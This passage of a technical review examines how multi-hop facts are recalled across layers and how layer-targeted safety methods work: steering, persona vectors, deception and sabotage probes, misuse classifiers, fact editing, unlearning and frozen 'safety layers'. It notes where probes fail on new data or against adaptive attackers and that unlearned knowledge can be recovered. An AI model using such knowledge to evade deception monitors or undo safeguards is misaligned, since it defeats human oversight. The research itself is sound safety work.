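The filter in the table should remove many such hits, since random text rarely resembles the question. It moved Llama 3's three-hop answers from layer 4.64 to 7.44, which makes many of the early readings there doubtful. In the four-hop questions, the answer still came first, but its lead fell from 1.37 layers to 0.78. A second filter, which kept the best tenth of outputs across all questions, left a lead of only 0.17 layers.

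As in Biran and colleagues' study, the averages mix different questions. The researchers therefore counted the Llama 3 questions where both the first bridge entity and the answer were decodable. The answer came strictly before the first bridge entity in 37.2% of the two-hop questions, 46.0% of the three-hop ones and 69.8% of the four-hop ones. Inversion was therefore already common with two hops, though the averages don't show it. The four-hop figure, based on 116 questions, is too high to come from two noisy readings that are equally likely to appear first. Biased noise could still explain it if longer chains more often end in the kind of well-known country or city that random text mentions. Counting how often equally common wrong answers appear in the same layers would help settle this.

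Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the model can add information after a researcher moves a state, and no filter based on similarity can remove this error. If the state contains only "Dallas", the model could still write that Dallas is a city in Texas, and Texas would then count as decodable from the state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared Patchscopes with a model given only the original text. On six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.64 from the text alone and 0.38 through Patchscopes. A correct reading may therefore show only that the state identifies the subject. This error would make bridge entities seem to appear too early at the subject, so the answer's true lead over them could be larger than the measured one.

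An average difference of 1.37 layers is small compared with the difference the choice of lens can make. *MicroLens* (2026) applies two lenses to the Dallas question in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model. At the word "Dallas", Texas appears from layer 7 with one lens but only from layer 22 with the logit lens.

### Comparing two token positions

The inversion compares a bridge entity at one token with an answer at another, which isn't a flaw in itself, because the last token at layer 4 can draw on other positions only through their lower layers. If the bridge entity, Stanton, really first appeared at layer 6 above "WALL-E", then the answer, Emeryville, can't have depended on it if it was already present at layer 4 above the last token.

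The argument fails if the bridge entity was available somewhere else. In the phrasing quoted earlier, "creator" comes after "WALL-E", so the model can't use it when computing the representation at the subject. The first hop might happen at "creator", which the researchers didn't decode in this comparison. Or the bridge entity may have been present at the subject earlier, in a form that Patchscopes missed.

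Even if the answer appeared before the bridge entities, the model could have computed it again later through them, so Emeryville's early appearance may have no effect on the final output.

### Whether the model uses the early answer

The researchers tested this by changing activations. They ran the model on the normal question and again with random noise added to the subject's embedding. They then copied one activation from the noisy run into the normal run and measured

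effect = P(answer, normal run) − P(answer, patched run)

In GPT-J, disturbing shallow activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than disturbing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, disturbing the last tokens had a much smaller effect than disturbing the subject. The researchers conclude that early recall at the last token acts like an intuition, which biases the final choice most in weaker models and on longer chains.

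But the two kinds of evidence come from different models. Llama 3 shows the inversion in its four-hop averages, but its early states at the last token matter little. Those states do matter in GPT-J, where the answer doesn't appear before the first bridge entity on average. The noise also damages whatever the state contains about the subject, so GPT-J might have lost its information about WALL-E rather than an early guess at Emeryville. A more precise test would replace the early answer with a different city and check whether the output changed to that city.

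### Shortcuts and the choice of questions

*Layer-Order Inversion* includes only questions whose separate facts the model knows, but the model may not use all of those facts to answer. For example, WALL-E is a Pixar film, so a model could go straight from the film to the studio without identifying the director, Andrew Stanton.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such questions. They dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours, or in which a later entity's name was part of an earlier one's. They then tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron without written reasoning, using only facts that each model could recall separately. The models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly, but no more than 12% of those with four or more hops.

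Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model, correctly answered 41% of the four-hop MQuAKE questions for which it knew every fact, the same share as for three hops. The two tests differ in their relations and prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a small model that had to complete each hop in turn would be unlikely to do so well on long chains, and no worse with four hops than with three, so shortcuts are a likely explanation.

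Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt, mixed with 16 decoy chains. When every entity had an invented name, the models answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops but only 4–29% of those with six. With real names, the six-hop figure rose to 36–71%, although the models answered only 2–6% from memory alone. Real names may help the model follow the chain, but they also let it pick the ending that best fits the start, and a loose association could be enough to pick the right one from 17 chains.

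Looking only at correct answers can also make shortcuts seem more common in longer chains. Suppose a model has a direct association for 20% of questions at every length, and otherwise has to complete the hops, each with a 60% chance of success. The share of its correct answers that come from direct associations is then

two hops: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6²) ≈ 41%

four hops: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6⁴) ≈ 66%

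The model works the same way at both lengths, but most of the long chains it gets right have shortcuts. Because these numbers are invented, they show only that selection could have caused the rise in inversion.

The failures fit this explanation too. When a model knew every fact but got the whole question wrong, Patchscopes detected later entities less often in the shallow layers, especially at the last token. The researchers attribute the failures partly to this weak recall, but those questions may equally have had no shortcut, and so nothing to recall early.

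### Family puzzles of two to ten hops

Family puzzles avoid the problem of memorised facts because the prompt contains every link. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", ending with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always one of 14 words, here "daughter". If models use their depth adaptively, longer chains should take more layers.

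Csordás and colleagues, and the authors behind *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, had found no such effect. Curth and colleagues suspect that looser measures of difficulty and averages over many answer tokens had hidden it, so they measured only the single token where the answer is due. They used the logit lens, which can miss an answer that the model has in another form, and activation patching. For the patching, they changed one relation in the story, such as "brother" to "father", and then copied single states from the original run into the changed run. If d is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, the recovery score is

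(d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed)

with negative values set to zero. If d is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, the score is 0.5. High recovery at the changed word means that its information hasn't yet moved on, or that the last token will fetch it from there directly. High recovery at the last token means that the information has arrived. Where both scores are low, the model is still combining it across positions.

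The evidence from pretrained models was limited. In several of the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. In most models, information left the changed word earlier in longer stories than in shorter ones. It also reached the last token earlier in longer stories when they contained only brothers and sisters, but this didn't hold for more varied families.

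Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. Models whose weights could all change gave clearer evidence of adaptive depth, since the right answer emerged later for longer chains. They also combined relations over more layers. But they lost the ability to model ordinary text and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in their training. Other models were trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, here in the attention parts. These models found the answer at about the same depth for every chain length. They handled the longer stories well, and the larger ones kept most of their general ability. Patching showed that both groups used more layers to combine information in longer chains. A general-purpose model may have fewer layers available for such puzzles because it uses its early layers for other work.

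The models didn't all take in the links in the same order. Most pretrained models brought the last relation to the final token last, while the fully retrained models brought the last relation first and the first relation last. Different orders can work because family relations can be combined in different groupings. For "Michael's son's sister's son", a model can first turn "son's sister" into "daughter" and then find "grandson". It can also first turn "sister's son" into "nephew", and the nephew of Michael's son is also Michael's grandson. Longer chains need more combining, but the model doesn't have to start at either end.

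### Which steps still have an order

The order of steps is less flexible when a model recalls facts from memory. The model may retrieve Austin as one of many capitals before it has found Texas, but it can't select Austin as the capital of Texas until it has found Texas. In that case, Patchscopes might detect Austin before Texas, but changing Texas to California would still change the answer.

So an inversion doesn't rule out dependence on the bridge entity. *MicroLens* gives an example of this dependence in Gemma. At the last token, Texas appeared at layer 23 and Austin at layer 26, and replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" changed the answer to Sacramento. The model answered only 25 of 46 such questions about American cities correctly. In most of its errors, on these and on similar questions about cities elsewhere, it either stopped halfway, as when it gave "Florida" for the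 capital of the state containing Tampa, or repeated the city.

Without shortcuts, each extra hop seems to need extra depth. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on chains of two to four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

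The order therefore holds between the links a model uses, which may be fewer than the links in the question. If a model goes directly from WALL-E to Pixar, it skips Stanton, but it still has to reach Pixar before it can choose Emeryville as Pixar's home. To find out which links matter, researchers could take the questions where the answer appears first and replace one bridge entity at a time in the model's internal states. If replacing Pixar with another studio changes the city, Emeryville was only a candidate when it first appeared. If no replacement changes the answer, even though the researchers have confirmed that the model can use the states they changed, the model probably took a shortcut.

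## Safety methods that target chosen layers

To make a model safer, developers push its residual stream away from an unwanted behaviour, train it to forget dangerous knowledge, or protect some layers while they finetune the rest (train them further on new data). They also use probes to detect lies and dangerous requests. Most of these methods act on one layer or a few neighbouring ones. Developers often choose the layer by trying many and keeping whichever works best, which doesn't by itself show that the layer performs the function they want to detect or change.

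### The window between writing and reading

In an invented example, the residual stream of a 32-layer model has an entry q that represents how harmful a request is, and an entry r that makes refusal more likely. On a harmful request, layer 10 raises q from 0 to 1. Layers 20, 24 and 28 each add the value of q to r, raising r from 0 to 3. No other layer reads or changes either entry.

Just after any layer, a researcher could read q with a probe, set q to 0 or subtract 1 from it.

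| After layer | Probe's reading of q | Final r after setting q to 0 | Final r after subtracting 1 from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Setting q to 0 has the same effect after any layer from 10 to 19, even though layers 11 to 19 do nothing with q. If a researcher tried this only after layers 5, 15 and 28, layer 15 would look like the place where the model detects harm. But the best layer to target lies between the layer that writes the feature and the layers that read it, and it doesn't have to perform the function itself.

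Which layers work depends on the method. A probe can read q at any layer from 10 upwards, including layer 30, where changing q no longer affects the answer. Subtracting 1 also works at layer 5, because the stream carries the −1 up to layer 10, where it cancels the 1 that layer adds. So the best layer for a probe and the best layer for changing the model's behaviour can differ, even for the same feature.

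Results will vary more within the window of a real model. An early change passes through more layers that may respond to it in unintended ways, and errors in predicting its effects grow from layer to layer. A late change cannot affect the layers that have already read the feature. Together, these effects could produce a clear peak at layer 15 even if layer 15 does nothing to the feature.

### Probes for lies and dangerous requests

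*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced linear probes, found that classes became steadily easier to separate with each successive layer of a network. It explained this as an indirect result of training, which requires the classes to be separable only at the last layer. Training has no such requirement for deception, so the best layer for a deception probe may be at any depth, and researchers have to search for it.

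*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) excluded the first 30% of layers when it chose the best layer for each probe. It also resampled the data to estimate how uncertain the peak was. This check is useful because small chance differences can determine which layer scores highest in a wide window.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, and reported values from 0.96 to 0.999. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes built with the same methods performed unevenly across other tests. One probe, based on role-play, scored between 0.39 and 0.94, and another between 0 and 0.96.

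The second probe compares a model's states at "Yes" and "No" in answer to the question "Are you being deceptive?" Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reversed the direction we would intuitively expect because the reversed one gave better results. The direction might therefore track something that often accompanies deception, so the probe is weak evidence that there is a stage at which the model decides to lie.

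Probes can still be useful monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one fixed layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best ones performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Accuracy improved further when the probe passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. These results informed Google DeepMind's use of probes in its public products. However, the researchers found that their techniques did little against attackers who adapt to them.

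Kramár and colleagues mainly worked on the problem of long inputs. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over tokens can dilute the signal. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt each score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.02. One of their new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. It did better on long prompts while still reading a single layer, so at least part of the difficulty came from where the information was in the text, not from its depth in the model.

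### One layer or several

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, trains a linear probe on the activations of several chosen layers, joined into one long vector. The probe screens every conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. The full system used about a fortieth as much compute as the team's earlier classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single technique that produced detailed answers to all the test questions.

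Cunningham and colleagues report that performance got worse as the probe read fewer layers. The residual stream's additive rule suggests one reason. For a probe that reads layers 10 and 20, with weights w_10 and w_20,

w_10 · h_10 + w_20 · h_20 = (w_10 + w_20) · h_10 + w_20 · (f_11 + … + f_20)

The two-layer probe can weight what was in the stream at layer 10 differently from what later layers added, whereas a probe on layer 20 alone has to use the same weights for both.

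Suppose that any mention of chemistry adds 1 along some direction by layer 10, and that harmful intent adds 1 along the same direction between layers 11 and 20. A probe that reads only layer 20 gets 1 for both a harmless chemistry question and a harmful question about something else. A probe that reads both layers can subtract the layer 10 value from the layer 20 value, which gives 0 for the chemistry question and 1 for the harmful one. Reading several layers can therefore help when information arrives at different depths. But a multi-layer probe also has more weights and can average out more noise, so its advantage doesn't prove that the function is spread over those layers.

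*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, trains a separate probe on each of six layers for some of its detectors and averages their scores. A layer's score is the difference between the probe's output for a transcript with a lie and its output for the same transcript with a truthful answer. The study keeps a layer if its probe's average loss near the end of training is below 0.6. A constant guess would have a loss of

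ln 2 ≈ 0.69

so the rule excludes only layers whose probes learn almost nothing. All six layers passed, and the highest loss was 0.51. This is what we would expect if the relevant information stayed readable over a wide range of depths.

Even within one layer, researchers disagree about how many directions a probe needs. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on the directions along which activations vary most. With only the first direction, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 in four models, but with ten or more it was nearly perfect. The paper concludes that deception isn't a single direction. However, a linear probe combines its inputs into one weighted direction, so the result may show only that the useful direction isn't the one with the most variation.

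### Steering and persona vectors

Steering changes what the model does by adding a vector v to the stream at a chosen layer:

h_l → h_l + αv

where α sets the strength. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used this method with *persona vectors*, which represent character traits such as a tendency to flatter the user. They compared a model's average activations in responses that showed a trait with those in responses that didn't. This gave one candidate vector for each layer, and they chose the layer where steering had the most effect on the trait.

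Successful steering is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but it doesn't show that the chosen layer produces the trait. In the invented example, steering at layer 15 works because layers 20, 24 and 28 read q afterwards. Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to monitor a model's traits. The best layer for steering may not be the best for monitoring, since information can remain readable after the model has finished using it.

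A feature's direction can change from layer to layer, so a vector from layer 12 may also work poorly at layer 18. A crosscoder could help because it gives each feature a direction at every layer. But later layers can still compensate for the intervention, whichever direction is used.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If the window argument is right, researchers should be able to change a fact at many layers, including some that don't store it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, can identify the best layer to edit. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to a subject's name so that the model can no longer recall a fact about it, then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that this recovers.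 In one example, noise in "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001, so layers that brought it back to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5.

Kevin Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose layer 6 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, for an editing method called ROME. ROME changes one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. Hase and colleagues applied it to 652 facts at nine different layers and scored each edit by

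[P(new answer, after) − P(new answer, before)] / [1 − P(new answer, before)]

Edit success had almost no relation to the tracing effect. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. The results were similar for other editing methods, and for edits meant to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

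These figures overstate the layer's importance. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. Most of the variation that the layer explains must therefore come from the poor results at layer 28. Those results also fit the window argument. ROME mainly changes what an MLP writes at the end of the subject's name, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry that information to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

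Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that five or ten other layers have built up. They found this surprising because earlier work had suggested that layer order matters a great deal, but the later reordering experiments make it less surprising.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" does not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where the model's states carry information about a fact, not where an edit will work best. It also helped researchers find a good token position for editing, the last token of the subject. The experiments used short factual prompts on two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so the results could differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

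### Unlearning that changes three layers

Unlearning is harder to judge, because developers want the knowledge removed from the model as well as from its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, along with an unlearning method called CUT. Later papers, such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), call this method RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning.

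The method trains the model to minimise

‖h_new(x_f) − [h_old(x_f) + cv]‖² + α‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

h_old and h_new are the states at one chosen layer before and after unlearning, x_f is text on a dangerous subject, and x_r is ordinary text. The vector v is the difference between the states for two prompts, one telling the model it is a novice in the subject and the other telling it that it is an expert. The first term pushes the states on dangerous text towards those for the novice prompt, and the second keeps the states on ordinary text as they were.

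Li and colleagues measured this loss at a single layer and changed only the MLPs in that layer and the two before it. They chose the layer by searching from the third layer to the last. So they didn't first find where the model stored the knowledge, although *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the method as acting on a "localized window of MLP layers".

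| Model | Biology questions, before and after | Cybersecurity questions, before and after | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5%, 29.3% | 42.9%, 24.9% | 58.5%, 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3%, 30.9% | 45.8%, 29.2% | 72.9%, 69.0% |

Guessing would score 25%, so changing three layers removed most of the models' ability to answer and reduced their general knowledge only slightly. They lost more knowledge in neighbouring subjects. For example, Zephyr's score on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

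Li and colleagues then trained linear probes on every layer of the unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They concluded that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. But the layers before the three changed ones compute the same states as in the original model, so unlearning can't explain why the probes fail there. The layers after the changed ones keep their original weights and may still store relevant facts. On dangerous text, these later layers now receive very unusual states, which could prevent them from using those facts and a linear probe from reading the answer. Li and colleagues also found that people with access to a model's weights can recover the knowledge.

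### Freezing the "safety layers"

Finetuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. To prevent this, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to find the layers responsible for recognising harmful requests and keep their weights fixed during finetuning (*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*).

The researchers began with the last token of the prompt, which belonged to a fixed template and so had the same embedding for every request. At each layer, they compared the angle between this token's states for two normal requests with the angle between its states for a normal and a harmful request. The two angles were almost the same in the first few layers, but a gap opened in the middle layers and later levelled off. They found no noticeable gap in versions of the models from before safety training.

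To find the exact boundaries, they multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a number slightly above or below 1. They then counted how many of 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs the model refused. Llama 2 7B normally refused 169. Scaling up the weights in layers 7 to 14 raised this to 268, and including layer 6 raised it to 297, but including layer 5 as well lowered it to 189. They therefore chose layers 6 to 14.

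Li and colleagues attribute the drop to strengthening an unrelated layer, which they say dilutes the influence of the safety layers. The drop could also happen because a stronger layer 5 changes the input to every layer above it. In that case, the boundary would partly measure how much disturbance the model tolerates.

The table shows how many of 520 harmful questions each model answered, before and after finetuning on harmless data. Layer numbers start from 0.

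| Model | Number of layers | Safety layers | Before finetuning | All layers finetuned | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 6–12 | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 6–14 | 1.3% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6–11 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% |

Freezing these layers hardly affected how well the models learned the new task. Freezing the layers before or after them gave little or no protection. In Llama 3, the figure was still 37.3% with all 19 later layers frozen. Freezing an equal share of scattered neurons that earlier work had linked to safety also gave almost no protection. So the weights in the chosen ranges seem to matter more for refusal than those elsewhere.

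It is less clear whether these layers are a stage that detects harm. The measurements cover only the last token, and the model may recognise a harmful request earlier, at the words of the request. Attention could then bring the result to the last token in layers 6 to 12. Freezing only part of a range gave weaker protection than freezing all of it, which suggests that several layers share whatever work the range does.

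Li and colleagues propose that models first process the sentence, then detect malicious intent, and then analyse the sentence's meaning. This order is hard to accept as a general account, because a model presumably has to understand some of a request's meaning before it can tell that the request is harmful. Li and colleagues also mention that Zhao and colleagues searched for safety layers by removing layers and measuring the damage, and found an entirely different range of layers in Llama 2. If safety were handled in a single stage, both studies should have found the same layers, but the two methods could have found different ones if some layers produce the relevant features and others use them.

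A more direct test would be to put the original safety layers back into a model after ordinary finetuning. Most of the refusals should return if those layers detect harm by themselves, but far fewer should return if those layers depend on others that have changed.

### Using the same layer for another model or topic

The layer numbers of safety layers don't transfer reliably between models. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini both have 32 layers, but their safety layers overlap only at layers 11 and 12. Relative depth doesn't transfer reliably either, because the safety layers start about 19% of the way up in both Llama models and about a third of the way up in Gemma and Phi. The search method worked in all four models, though, so developers may be able to find the layers in a new model by running the same search.

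There is less evidence about topics. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested its probes on new domains at the layer that worked best on the original one. A probe can fail such a test because its direction doesn't fit the new topic or because the best layer has moved. Researchers could separate these explanations by training and testing probes for both topics at every layer. The uneven scores in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* could also have either explanation, though the differences between probes suggest that the choice of training examples matters a lot.

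### Which methods need to find the right layers

A probe needs only one layer where the information is readable. If layers 6 to 15 each add 0.1 to q in the invented example, a probe reads 0.5 after layer 10 and 1 after layer 15. Spreading the computation across layers therefore weakens an early probe but has little effect on a later one. A developer can also probe several layers at once with little extra computation.

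Steering has to happen before the model has finished using the feature. When ten layers build q, setting it to 0 after layer 10 doesn't stop the next five layers from adding 0.5, so q ends at 0.5 and r at 1.5 instead of 0. Subtracting 1 from q after layer 10 still brings r to 0, because the later additions bring q from -0.5 back to 0. But if some layers start reading q at layer 12, while others are still writing it, no single layer comes after all the writing and before all the reading. A fixed subtraction would then be too large for the first layers that read q or would come too late for them, so a developer might have to steer at several layers. Edits that override a fact have the same limits.

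Freezing depends much more than steering does on whether the computation really happens in the chosen layers. In the original example, layer 15 is an excellent place to steer, but freezing it would protect nothing because finetuning could still change layer 10, which writes q. If ten layers each write a tenth of q, freezing three of them directly protects only three tenths of it. The layers that read q need protection too. The more layers a model spreads the computation across, the more layers a developer has to freeze, and the less freedom the model has to learn the new task.

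Unlearning can belong to either group, depending on what developers want. To stop a model from giving dangerous answers, they need only a range of layers where they can disrupt its states. To remove the knowledge itself, they have to find all the weights that store it. If the knowledge were spread evenly over ten layers, changing three could suppress every dangerous answer and still leave 70% of the knowledge in the model. Developers couldn't distinguish suppression from removal by testing only the model's answers.
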